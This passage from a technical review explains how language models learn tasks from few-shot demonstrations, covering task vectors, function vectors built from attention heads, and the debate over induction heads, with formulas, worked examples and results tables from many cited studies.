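Here $c$ runs over the possible labels. Suppose a few-shot prompt gives the correct label 90% and the other label 10%, while the injected vector gives them 60% and 40%. The top answer is correct in both cases, but the divergence is about 0.23 nats, so the vector has lost some of the effect of the demonstrations. In Kwon and colleagues' tests on two models and four classification datasets, accuracy tended to be higher when the divergence was smaller, with most correlations stronger than 0.6.

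The vector still works for simple tasks on more recent models, but it preserves less of the accuracy gained from demonstrations. Xiong and colleagues tested it in 2026 on two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, allowing answers of several tokens. The vector reached 87 to 95% accuracy at capitalising a sequence of letters, compared with 100% for eight demonstrations. It reached 30 to 53% at translating single words from English to French, compared with 66 to 71% for eight demonstrations. It did far worse on tasks such as reversing a list.

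### Why a middle layer works best

The choice of layer matters a great deal. Hendel and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at a similar middle layer in all their models, though the models had between 28 and 60 layers. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) repeated the layer sweep with Llama 3 8B on 1,000 much more varied tasks, such as rewriting a sentence or sorting a topic into a category. The average again peaked at a middle layer, the 15th of 32, but the vector helped much more on some kinds of task than on others.

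The split into $\mathcal{A}$ and $f$ predicts a peak in the middle layers. In an early layer, the arrow's hidden state does not yet contain enough information from the demonstrations. In a late layer, it already contains the answer for the dummy input, and too few layers remain to compute a new one.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, found direct signs of both stages. They collected the last arrow's hidden state from 100 prompts for each of several tasks and measured how tightly the states cluster by task. For two tasks $t$ and $t'$, their measure is

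$$\frac{\text{var}_t + \text{var}_{t'}}{2\,\lVert \bar{h}_t - \bar{h}_{t'} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}_t$ is the mean hidden state for task $t$ and $\text{var}_t$ is the average squared distance of that task's states from the mean. Suppose both variances are 4. If the two means are 10 apart, the measure is 8/200 = 0.04. If they are only 2 apart, it is 8/8 = 1, and the two clusters overlap. Summed over all pairs of tasks, the measure fell through the early layers and rose again in the later ones. It was lowest at the layer where an injected vector worked best. Up to that layer, applying the unembedding matrix to the hidden state rarely gave the right answer. After it, the accuracy of this readout rose quickly.

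The same U-shaped curve appeared in Llama 3, Pythia, GPT-J and DeepSeek-Coder, and in Mamba, a type of language model without attention heads. So we can't infer how attention is involved from tight clusters in the middle layers alone.

### Demonstrations of one task, a vector from another

The two-run procedure removes the demonstrations from the second prompt, so it cannot test whether a model would use them in its later layers if they were there. To test this, Hendel and colleagues gave the model demonstrations of task A and a test input, but overwrote the last arrow's hidden state at layer $L$ with a vector from task B. Both tasks take the same kind of input, so the answer shows which task the model is doing.

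| Demonstrations (task A) | Injected vector (task B) | Accuracy on A, no injection | Accuracy on B, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Uppercase | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present to gerund | 96% | 95% |

The model mostly followed the vector. Hendel and colleagues concluded that it relies mainly on $\theta$ and largely disregards the demonstrations.

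The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The patch overwrites the position where the model would have stored task A, and the result shows that the later layers do not recover task A from the demonstrations once that state is gone. But the arrow's later query vectors also depend on its hidden state, so the patch changes where the later heads attend. In an undisturbed run, those heads may well attend to the "next letter" demonstrations. With the uppercase vector in place, their queries may no longer match those demonstrations. The result could therefore also be consistent with the attention-steering hypothesis.

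The list pair has another weakness. Without demonstrations, the three LLaMA models gave the first item for 77 to 96% of lists, so a patch that only erased the "last item" task might have produced much of the 78%. The other two pairs don't have this problem, because the models scored close to zero on uppercase and gerunds without demonstrations.

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, tested the role of the later layers without overwriting anything. They prompted several models to translate sentences between English and French, and blocked all attention to the demonstrations from a chosen layer onwards. LLaMA 7B, which has 32 layers, translated into English about as well as normal if it could read the demonstrations up to about layer 14. For translation into French it needed them up to about layer 18, and GPT-Neo 2.7B needed them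 up to about layer 25 of 32. So a model can do without the demonstrations in its later layers, at least for translation.

When Sia and colleagues also blocked attention to the sentence to be translated, LLaMA 7B and GPT-Neo never reached their normal translation quality, whichever layer the block started from. This fits an $f$ that still has to read $x$. However, the mask left the hidden states of the whole test sentence in place, and these could also attend to the demonstrations in the early layers, so the task information may have been spread over many tokens rather than stored in one vector.

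$\mathcal{A}$ also does not have to end at a single layer. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of mask on Llama 3.1 8B and three other models, with tasks that combine two steps. One task was to give the capitalised opposite of a word, so that "fast" becomes "Slow". When they hid the demonstrations from certain middle layers onwards, the model could still find the opposite but no longer capitalised it, because the two rules had entered the computation at different depths.

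### Clusters and decoded words

If $\theta$ represents the task, it should stay much the same when the demonstrations and the dummy input change. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task with LLaMA 7B, varying both. They plotted the vectors with t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. Each task formed its own cluster, and related tasks, such as the translation tasks, lay near one another. In the full activation space, too, two vectors for the same task were typically closer than two vectors for different tasks.

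Some of this separation could come from the words in the prompts. A French-to-English prompt contains many French words and a next-letter prompt many single letters, so their hidden states would probably differ even if the model had not worked out the task. The letter tasks of Jiang and colleagues are a better control. The hidden states still separated by task, even though the demonstrations all start from letters, as in "a → b" for the next letter and "a → A" for uppercase, and every prompt ends with the same test input.

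Hendel and colleagues also applied the unembedding matrix to the vectors to see which words scored highest. For LLaMA 13B, the top 20 words for French-to-English translation included "English" and "translate", and those for the previous-letter task included "alphabet" and "preceding". None of these words had appeared in the prompts. But the same lists contain "Mason", "Stuart" and other words with no apparent connection to the task. In GPT-J, the vector for capitals gave mostly cities and the vector for gerunds gave words such as "getting" and "working", which are possible answers rather than descriptions of the task. A vector can evidently work without decoding to anything readable, since Pythia 12B's vector for capitals gave mostly single letters but raised accuracy from 19% to 58%.

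*Task vectors & analogy making in LLMs* describes an informal test in which Llama 2 had to reverse short sequences of numbers. Decoding the output of a middle layer's attention produced the word "reverse", but subtracting that word's direction did not change the model's answer. This single test suggests that a readable word may be a by-product of the computation instead of a part of it.

### How the model uses an injected vector

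Hendel and colleagues acknowledged the main limits of their study. The tasks were simple, every answer was a single token, and they could not explain how the model builds the vector or uses it. Todd and colleagues, working at about the same time, studied how the model builds a similar vector and traced it to the outputs of particular attention heads.

In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained task vectors instead of extracting them. They added a vector to the last token's hidden state on zero-shot prompts and adjusted it by gradient descent until the model gave the right answers, keeping the model's weights fixed. They compared it with Hendel and colleagues' extracted vector at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, on seven datasets ranging from capitals to film reviews. Average accuracy was 37.8% with the extracted vector, 83.5% with the trained one, and just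 under 80% with ordinary few-shot prompts. One vector in one place can therefore be enough for these tasks. This doesn't show that demonstrations produce such a vector, because gradient descent fitted this one directly to correct answers.

Yang and colleagues then tested which half of an attention head the trained vector acts on. They multiplied the vector by the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ of every later head, summed the results, and injected the sum in place of the original vector. This restored much of the gain in accuracy, which suggests that a large part of the effect runs through value content. Later heads at the last token seem to read the vector from that same token and turn it into output that favours the right answers. This does not require the heads' attention patterns to change, although the test did not measure how much such changes might add.

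The trained vectors also suggest why some task vectors decode to nonsense. Vectors trained for late layers decoded to words related to the task, while those trained for early layers decoded to unrelated words. Yang and colleagues estimated how the remaining layers transform an early vector and found that the transformation is close to linear and includes a rotation. When they applied this rotation to the early vectors, those vectors also decoded to task words.

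## Function vectors built from attention heads

A hidden state holds everything the model has computed at a token so far, including much that is unrelated to the task. Todd and colleagues (2023, presented at ICLR 2024) traced the task information to a small set of attention heads. They summed the average outputs of these heads into a single vector, called the function vector. Adding it to the hidden state while a model processed a zero-shot prompt made the model do the task.

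### From an average hidden state to single heads

They first ran a simpler experiment, in which they gave GPT-J antonym prompts with demonstrations and averaged the last token's hidden state at each layer. Then they gave GPT-J zero-shot prompts with new words and added the average to the last token's hidden state. Hendel and colleagues had overwritten the hidden state, but adding keeps whatever the model has already stored there about the test input. With the average from layer 12 of 28, GPT-J gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time.

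The prompts ended in different test inputs, so the average could not simply hold the answer to one of them. It did hold whatever else the prompts had in common, such as their format. To get a cleaner vector, Todd and colleagues went through the attention heads one by one:

1. For each task $t$, run the model on 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each, all of which it answers correctly. Record the output of every head at the last token and average it over the prompts.
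2. Make prompts for the same task with shuffled labels, so that each input has a random output from the task next to it, as in "hot → slow, tall → wet".
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace the output of a single head with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Average this rise over shuffled prompts and over tasks, and rank the heads by the result.
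5. Add up the step 1 averages of the top-ranked heads.

In symbols, write $P_t$ for the set of intact prompts and $a_{\ell j}(p)$ for the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on prompt $p$. The average from step 1 is

$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

The rise in step 3 is the head's causal indirect effect. For a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ with correct answer $y$,

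$$\text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}) = P\big(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a_{\ell j} := \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}\big) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

The name comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of an effect passes through some intermediate variable. Here the effect is that of the demonstrations on the answer, and the intermediate variable is the head. With $K$ tasks, $M$ shuffled prompts per task, and $\tilde{p}_{t,m}$ for shuffled prompt number $m$ of task $t$, the average indirect effect is

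$$\text{AIE}(a_{\ell j}) = \frac{1}{K M} \sum_{t=1}^{K} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde{p}_{t,m})$$

and the function vector for task $t$ is the sum over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of top-ranked heads:

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Here is an example with two heads, two tasks, one shuffled prompt per task and invented probabilities:

| Run | "cold" as the opposite of "hot" | "Paris" as the capital of France | Average effect |
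|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 0.10 | 0.30 | |
| Head A replaced | 0.18 (+0.08) | 0.34 (+0.04) | +0.06 |
| Head B replaced | 0.11 (+0.01) | 0.29 (−0.01) | 0.00 |

The function vector would include head A but not head B. If head A's antonym average were $(1, 0)$ and another selected head's were $(0, 2)$, the antonym function vector would be their sum, $(1, 2)$.

The real effects were similarly small. The strongest head in GPT-J had an average indirect effect of about 0.053, and the strongest in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 about 0.037, so no single head restored much of the task. Todd and colleagues used ten heads for GPT-J because adding more helped little on most tasks. For larger models, they increased the number roughly in proportion to the model's total number of heads, up to 100 for the largest Llama 2. Both GPT-J and the largest Llama 2 therefore used about 2% of their heads.

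The set $\mathcal{A}$ of attention heads is the same for every task. In GPT-J it contains ten heads, so the antonym vector and the capitals vector differ only in what those ten heads output. Most of the ten are in the early-middle layers. At the last token, they attend mainly to the outputs in the demonstrations, much as induction heads would, but only three of them also behave like induction heads on random repeated text.

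The procedure replaces a head's whole output, which depends on both where the head attends and what it copies. A high causal indirect effect therefore shows that the head carries useful information about the task, but not whether the demonstrations changed where it attends or what it copies.

### What the ranking leaves out

Replacing one head at a time means choosing heads individually, which ignores how they depend on one another, as Yang and colleagues point out in their work on trained task vectors. For example, two heads that help only when used together could both rank low.

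The ranking also gives a negative score to any head that makes the correct answer less likely, which keeps it out of the vector however strongly it responds to the task. Such heads seem to exist. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied three small Pythia models that had to infer a hidden rule from four labelled pairs of numbers, for example "A if the numbers add up to more than 7, otherwise B". Using a different method from Todd and colleagues, Wang selected heads that respond to the demonstration labels and found that some supported the correct label and others suppressed it. Setting the output of the suppressing heads to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family.

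In the smallest model, on one of the rule families, removing the supporting heads lowered the margin of the correct label by 0.25 nats, removing the suppressing heads raised it by 0.29, and removing both changed almost nothing. Testing the heads only as a group would have suggested that they do not matter. The models were not good at these tasks; this one's accuracy went from 54.6% to 61.4%, where guessing gives about 50%. A group that suppressed the correct label on one rule task also supported correct answers on antonyms. A function vector is therefore better evidence of what the helpful heads carry than of the combined effect of all the heads that respond to the task.

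The search also takes a lot of computation. With GPT-J's 448 heads, 18 tasks and 25 shuffled prompts per task, it requires about 200,000 runs with a replaced head. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) rank the heads with a single forward pass. They predict a head's output from how much it attends, on average over a large body of text, from one kind of token to another, then measure how far the actual output departs from the prediction. Heads with large departures on few-shot prompts are good ones for building a function vector. The resulting vectors, which sum the departures instead of the full outputs, worked about as well as those from causal mediation.

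### How much of the task the vector preserves

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors on six main tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tense and plurals. They added each vector to the last token's hidden state about a third of the way through the model, which is layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 26 of 80 in the largest Llama 2. The averages over the six tasks were:

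| Model and vector | Shuffled labels | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no vector | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, average hidden state | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), no vector | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX, function vector | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters), no vector | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2, function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

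These figures count only test inputs that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations. The 57.5% therefore means that the vector preserved a little over half of what GPT-J could do with demonstrations, not that GPT-J got 57.5% of all words right. When Todd and colleagues kept all test inputs, GPT-J's scores fell only slightly, and only on a few tasks.

The shuffled-label column is the easier test, because a shuffled prompt still shows the format and the kind of answer, whereas a zero-shot prompt shows neither. GPT-J reached 39.1% on shuffled prompts without any vector, which fits the finding of Min and colleagues that models can often recognise a familiar task from wrongly paired examples. Even the average hidden state raised this to 79.5%. On zero-shot prompts, the average hidden state added only 4 points, while the function vector added 52.

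On 34 other tasks, including many that ask for one item from a list, function vectors reached 46.1% zero-shot accuracy in GPT-J and 74.2% in the largest Llama 2. In GPT-J, they had little effect on giving a synonym, lowercasing the first letter of a word, naming an athlete's sport or judging the sentiment of a film review.

Later tests on many more models were less favourable. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) compared function vectors with ordinary five-shot prompts on 11 tasks and up to 36 models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. With roughly the original settings, the vector reached 90% of five-shot accuracy in 20% of the combinations of model and task. When they also varied the number of heads and multiplied the vector by anything from 0.5 to 64, the figure rose to 52%. This estimate is generous because they took the best setting for each combination.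 By the same measure, the hidden-state task vectors of Hendel and colleagues reached 35%.

A small set of heads was not always enough. For capital cities in Mistral 7B, the vector had no effect until Da Silva and colleagues included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. Translation from English into other languages also tended to need more heads than translation into English. In these cases, task information seems to be spread across many heads, so "a handful of heads" describes GPT-J better than language models in general.

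Other replications had mixed results. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) reports that function vectors restored accuracy on shuffled-label prompts across 40 tasks in most of the models it covers, but not in Pythia 2.8B. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that this model's heads may be too small, with 80 dimensions each instead of the 128 in other models of similar size. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors worked on zero-shot prompts in Qwen3 models but not in Gemma 3. In the successful cases, the vector mostly had to come from the colon right before an answer, and vectors from other prompt tokens had little effect.

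### Function vectors in ordinary text

If the vector only continued a question-and-answer pattern, it should fail in running text. Todd and colleagues wrote sentence openings such as "When I think of x, I usually", put a test word in place of x, and added the antonym vector to GPT-J. They added it at the last token of the opening and again at every token the model generated. An antonym then appeared within five tokens in 46 to 68% of completions, depending on the opening. Without the vector it appeared in at most 2.7%. (The vectors also survived changes to the question-and-answer template, with lower and more variable accuracy.)

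One test prompt called for a synonym instead of an antonym. Without the antonym vector, GPT-J completed "The word erroneous can be understood as a synonym for" with a word like "wrong". With the vector, it wrote "correct". Across all test words, GPT-J with the vector completed this prompt with an antonym 52.7% of the time, so the vector often overrode an explicit cue in the text.

Other vectors had similar effects. With the capitals vector, GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with "you think of Amsterdam" instead of a remark about tulips and windmills. The right capital appeared in 72.4% of completions of this opening, up from 7.4% without the vector. Results varied with the wording. The past-tense vector scored 67.2% after "When I think of the word "x", it usually means" but only 16.1% after "When I think of x, I usually".

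With the English-to-French vector added, GPT-J sometimes translated the test word and then continued in French. Todd and colleagues took this as a sign that the vector captures more than single-word translation. But they added the vector at every new token, so the repeated intervention may have caused the model to continue in French.

### The collapse in late layers

Function vectors work best in the early and middle layers. Their effect falls sharply, almost to zero, about two thirds of the way through the model. In the largest Llama 2, this happens after about layer 48 of 80.

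A function vector works less well when added near the end of the model than in the middle. Hidden states accumulate by addition, so a vector that directly raised the scores of the right words should work equally well in both places. Todd and colleagues therefore concluded that the function vector triggers nonlinear computation in later layers rather than performing the task itself. They compared it to a reference to a function in a computer program, which identifies a procedure for the program to run.

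The collapse shows that the vector needs further processing, but that processing could in principle be linear. If later layers simply rotated the vector towards the right words, much as they do with the trained vectors of Yang and colleagues, then adding the unrotated vector after those layers would also fail. Late layers can use a suitable vector, since vectors trained for those layers worked there, though less well than those trained for early layers.

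However, the evidence for this rotation comes from film reviews, which are a special case because there are only two labels. A vector can help by raising the scores of both, while the model uses the review to choose between them. For capital cities, by contrast, the vector has to favour Paris for France and Damascus for Syria. If the later layers responded to the vector in a purely linear way, it would raise the scores of the same words by the same amounts for every country.

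Todd and colleagues checked which words the capitals vector actually raises in GPT-J:

| Test input | Rise in log-probability of local cities | Rise for "London" |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | "Pret" (Pretoria) 4.7, "Johannes" (Johannesburg) 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Syria | "Damascus" 4.9, "Aleppo" 3.8 | 2.2 |

A rise of 4.7 makes a word about 110 times as likely, while a rise of 1.3 makes it less than four times as likely. The words that gained most depended on the country, even though the vector was the same. This dependence is better evidence of nonlinear processing than the collapse in late layers, because it shows that the model combines the vector with the test input.

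It also shows that accuracy can understate the effect. Given "wolf", GPT-J with the French vector produced a wrong word, but the vector made the first token of "loup" about 500 times as likely.

### A simpler explanation: likely output words

A function vector might contain only a list of suitable answers. The capitals vector would then make all capitals more likely, and the model would use information it already has to pick the one that fits the country.

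The vectors do contain some information of this kind. When Todd and colleagues applied GPT-J's unembedding matrix to the capitals vector, the top words were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". The past-tense vector gave "received" and "changed". The antonym vector gave words about opposition, such as "negate" and "counterpart", but the French vector gave meaningless fragments.

To test whether these words are enough, they built new vectors by optimisation. A new vector had to produce the same probabilities as the function vector for its top 100 decoded words, but was otherwise free to differ. In another version, it had to match the probabilities of all 50,000 or so words in the vocabulary. Zero-shot accuracy in GPT-J was:

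| Task | Function vector | Matches top 100 words | Matches whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

A vector with the same top 100 words as the function vector was almost useless for antonyms, so those words alone don't explain the function vector's effect on that task. The same is true of capitalisation and translation into French. The words explain more of the effect for country capitals, where the vector that matched them reached 58.1% accuracy.

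The whole-vocabulary column is harder to interpret. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so an exact match on 50,000 probabilities should be more than enough to determine the vector's direction, which would explain why accuracy partly recovers. The remaining gap may come from small errors in the match or from the vector's length, which layer normalisation removes before decoding. The experiment therefore rules out the explanation that the vector encodes only a short list of answers, but it cannot show that the vector contains information that no decoding would reveal.

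The words a vector decodes to are also a poor guide to whether it works. The sentiment vector decoded to "positive" and "negative", and the vector for athletes to "basketball" and "football", but both had little effect in GPT-J. The French vector worked fairly well, although it decoded to nonsense.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found the same mismatch in six newer models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Vectors with more than 90% accuracy decoded to fragments such as "aber" and "oman", and correct answers made up at most 3.5% of the top 50 words on average. The comparison with Todd and colleagues is loose because Nadaf subtracted the average hidden state without demonstrations from the average with them, rather than summing head outputs. The zero-shot prompts also named the task, as in "The opposite of x is", so the vector was not the only source of information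 about it.

There is a separate argument against another simple explanation, that the vector works like the step from "king" to "queen" in word embeddings. Suppose adding a fixed vector $v$ to the embedding of any word gave the embedding of its opposite. Then

$$\text{big} + v = \text{small}, \qquad \text{small} + v = \text{big}$$

and therefore $2v = 0$, which means that $v$ does nothing. The days of the week lead to the same contradiction after seven steps. Yet a single function vector can handle such cycles. With the vector for "next item", GPT-J answered "Monday" for Sunday, "January" for December and "a" for z. Without it, GPT-J just repeated the test input in all three cases.

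### Adding and subtracting tasks

Todd and colleagues also asked whether one can build a function vector for a new task from the vectors of other tasks. Take the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". First-Copy gives "Italy", Last-Copy gives "France" and First-Capital gives "Rome". Last-Capital should give "Paris". If a function vector represents the position in the list and the operation on the item separately, then

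$$v_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

To see why, suppose each task has two coordinates. The first is 0 for "first" and 1 for "last", and the second is 0 for "copy" and 1 for "capital". Then Last-Copy is $(1, 0)$, First-Capital is $(0, 1)$ and First-Copy is $(0, 0)$, so the formula gives $(1, 1)$, which is Last-Capital.

In GPT-J, this worked well for some tasks and badly for others. The scores here include all test inputs, whether or not the model gets them right with demonstrations:

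| Operation on the last item | Ten demonstrations | Function vector from demonstrations | Composed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Product to company | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Present to past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Antonym | 25% | 2% | 7% |
| English to French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

For capitals, the composed vector was nearly twice as accurate as ten demonstrations, but this result depends on the model. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the composed vector scored 37% on the same task, compared with 86% for ten demonstrations. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the composed vector scored 94% and ten demonstrations scored 81%.

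Composition failed on the French task in every model. The largest Llama 2 reached 84% with demonstrations but only 17% with the composed vector. The vector taken directly from demonstrations of the combined task scored just 13%, so function vectors work poorly for this task even without the arithmetic.

Yang and colleagues had more success with French when they trained one vector to translate English words into French and another to turn masculine nouns into feminine ones. With the sum of the two, Llama 3.1 8B could turn "actor" into "actrice", and it did better on such words than with ordinary demonstrations. The model can therefore use a sum of two task vectors even for translation, although trained vectors may combine better when added than those a model forms from demonstrations.

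## Which attention heads few-shot learning depends on

Function vectors come from the heads that do most to restore the right answer on few-shot prompts. An older account holds that few-shot learning depends mainly on induction heads, which copy tokens from earlier in the text. The two accounts roughly correspond to the two hypotheses, because an induction head is useful for finding the right token to read, while a function vector head contributes to a task representation.

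### How an induction head works

Take a random sequence of words that begins to repeat, such as "lamp river seven cloud lamp". The obvious next word is "river". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers can produce it:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at "river" reads the token just before it. It adds to river's hidden state the information that "lamp" came before.
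2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "lamp" computes a query that matches tokens preceded by "lamp". The key of "river" now carries that information, so the head attends to "river".
3. The induction head copies what it reads, which raises the score of "river" as the next token.

The information that the previous-token head moves through its values thus determines where the induction head attends. Olsson and colleagues count a head as an induction head if, on repeated random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the predicted probability of that token (copying).

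Literal copying would fail on the colour prompt. An induction head at the last arrow would attend to the words after the earlier arrows, "Red" and "Green", and raise the scores of both, although the answer is "Yellow". Copying is more useful in classification, where the right label has usually already appeared in the prompt.

Olsson and colleagues therefore proposed that induction heads in large models also match tokens that are similar but not identical. They tested a 13-billion-parameter model on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colons, one head put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier positions. The same head also copied random sequences, so it met the strict definition of an induction head.

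### Loss at token 500 and at token 50

To measure in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues did not use few-shot prompts. They compared a model's loss, the negative log-probability of the correct next token, at two places in ordinary text:

$$D = \text{loss at token 50} - \text{loss at token 500}$$

They subtracted in the opposite order, but with this order, a larger $D$ means more in-context learning. If the average loss is 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, then $D = 0.4$, and the extra text makes the correct token about 1.5 times as likely.

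Olsson and colleagues measured $D$ throughout the training of 34 transformers. In models with at least two layers, it rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never improved much. When they changed the architecture so that each key could include the previous token's key, one-layer models also improved, and deeper models improved earlier than they had without the change.

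In small models without multilayer perceptrons, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of $D$. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their large models and called the evidence for those models correlational. They also noted that other mechanisms combining heads across layers might form at the same time as induction heads.

$D$ ended at about 0.4 nats in both small and large models. But Pan and colleagues found that larger models are better at learning abstract labels from demonstrations, so $D$ probably misses much of what a few-shot test measures.

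### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, used few-shot accuracy instead. They ranked the heads of Llama 3 8B and InternLM2 20B by prefix matching and replaced the outputs of the top heads with averages. In one task, the model had to label strings like "X H X H" as "Foo" and random strings as "Bar". Accuracy with ten demonstrations was as follows, where guessing gives 50%:

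| Intervention | Llama 3 8B | InternLM2 20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Remove the top 1% of induction heads | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Block only the induction pattern in those heads | 65.3% | 72.1% |
| Remove a random 1% of heads | 85.9% | 86.9% |

Ablating 1% of Llama 3 8B's heads, about ten of 1,024, thus removed most of the benefit of the demonstrations. In the third row, Crosbie and Shutova blocked only attention to tokens that had followed similar ones among the labels, colons and line breaks. For example, a colon could no longer attend to the labels after earlier colons. They did not change attention between the letters, so an inability to notice the repetition inside "X H X H" probably does not explain the loss.

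Ordinary classification tasks gave similar results. When Llama 3 had to classify sentences as subjective or objective, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut its gain from ten demonstrations by 64%, while removing random heads cut it by 12%.

These experiments show that the selected heads and the way they route information matter, but not that the heads are useful because they perform literal induction. Todd and colleagues' function vector heads also attend mainly to the outputs in the demonstrations, so a head could rank high as an induction head but matter because of the task information it carries.

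### Two scores for every head

Yin and Steinhardt tried to separate the two kinds of head by giving every head in 12 models two scores. They used seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

For the induction score, they generated 50 random tokens $r_1, \ldots, r_{50}$ and repeated them as $r'_1, \ldots, r'_{50}$. With $\alpha(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$ for the attention that a head at the repeated token pays to the token after its first copy, the score is

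$$S_I = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$$

divided by the total attention, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and averaged over 1,000 random sequences. (The token after $r_{50}$ is $r'_1$.) A perfect induction head would score 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over the whole sequence would score about 0.014.

The function vector score, $S_{FV}$, is Todd and colleagues' causal indirect effect, averaged over prompts and tasks.

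$S_I$ depends only on where the head attends, measured on text that contains no task, while $S_{FV}$ depends on the head's whole output and its effect on the answer.

Yin and Steinhardt defined induction heads and function vector heads as the top 2% of heads on the corresponding score. In seven of the 12 models, no head belonged to both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15%. The two scores are still correlated. In most models, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on the function vector score.

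### Sparing the other kind of head

Yin and Steinhardt then removed between 1 and 20% of a model's heads, in order of one score or the other, by fixing each head's output at its average. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, using 100 prompts per task, each with ten demonstrations. They had computed the function vector scores on 26 other tasks, so they did not choose the heads for their effect on the test tasks.

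At first, removing function vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, but removing induction heads still did more damage than removing random ones, as Crosbie and Shutova would predict. However, this result is hard to interpret because heads' induction and function vector scores are correlated. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, so a function vector head at the 90th percentile of induction scores ranks about 100th by induction score. Removing the top 20% of heads by induction score, about 205, therefore removes that head too.

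They therefore repeated the experiment, but kept the top 2% of function vector heads when removing induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when removing function vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still reduced accuracy a lot, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds mattered about equally.

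This is good evidence that large models don't need heads that are only induction heads, at least on these tasks. But the comparison favours function vector heads, even with separate test tasks, because the function vector score already selects heads by their effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score comes from random text. The heads left intact may also use induction-like routing to find the demonstration outputs, and ablation can't separate this routing from what the heads copy.

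### Why the earlier results differed

The choice of measure explains most of the conflict with Olsson and colleagues. When Yin and Steinhardt computed $D$ on 10,000 texts, the ranking reversed. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced $D$ more than removing function vector heads did, though the difference was smaller in larger models.

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, show how this can happen. They repeated the ablations, with the same exclusion rule, on models of about 3 billion parameters and plotted the loss at each position in the text. Beyond the first few tokens, removing function vector heads raised the loss by a roughly constant amount, while removing induction heads raised it more at later positions. $D$ can therefore fail to detect a head that matters equally throughout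 the text. Suppose the loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, so $D$ is 0.4. If removing function vector heads adds 0.2 at both positions, $D$ is still 0.4. If removing induction heads adds 0.05 at token 50 and 0.2 at token 500, $D$ falls to 0.25.

Crosbie and Shutova also used few-shot accuracy, so the choice of measure does not explain why their results conflict. The likely reason is that they did not exclude function vector heads when they ablated induction heads. Model size also matters, since much of the early evidence for induction heads came from very small models, where these heads do contribute to few-shot accuracy.

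### Evidence in favour of induction heads

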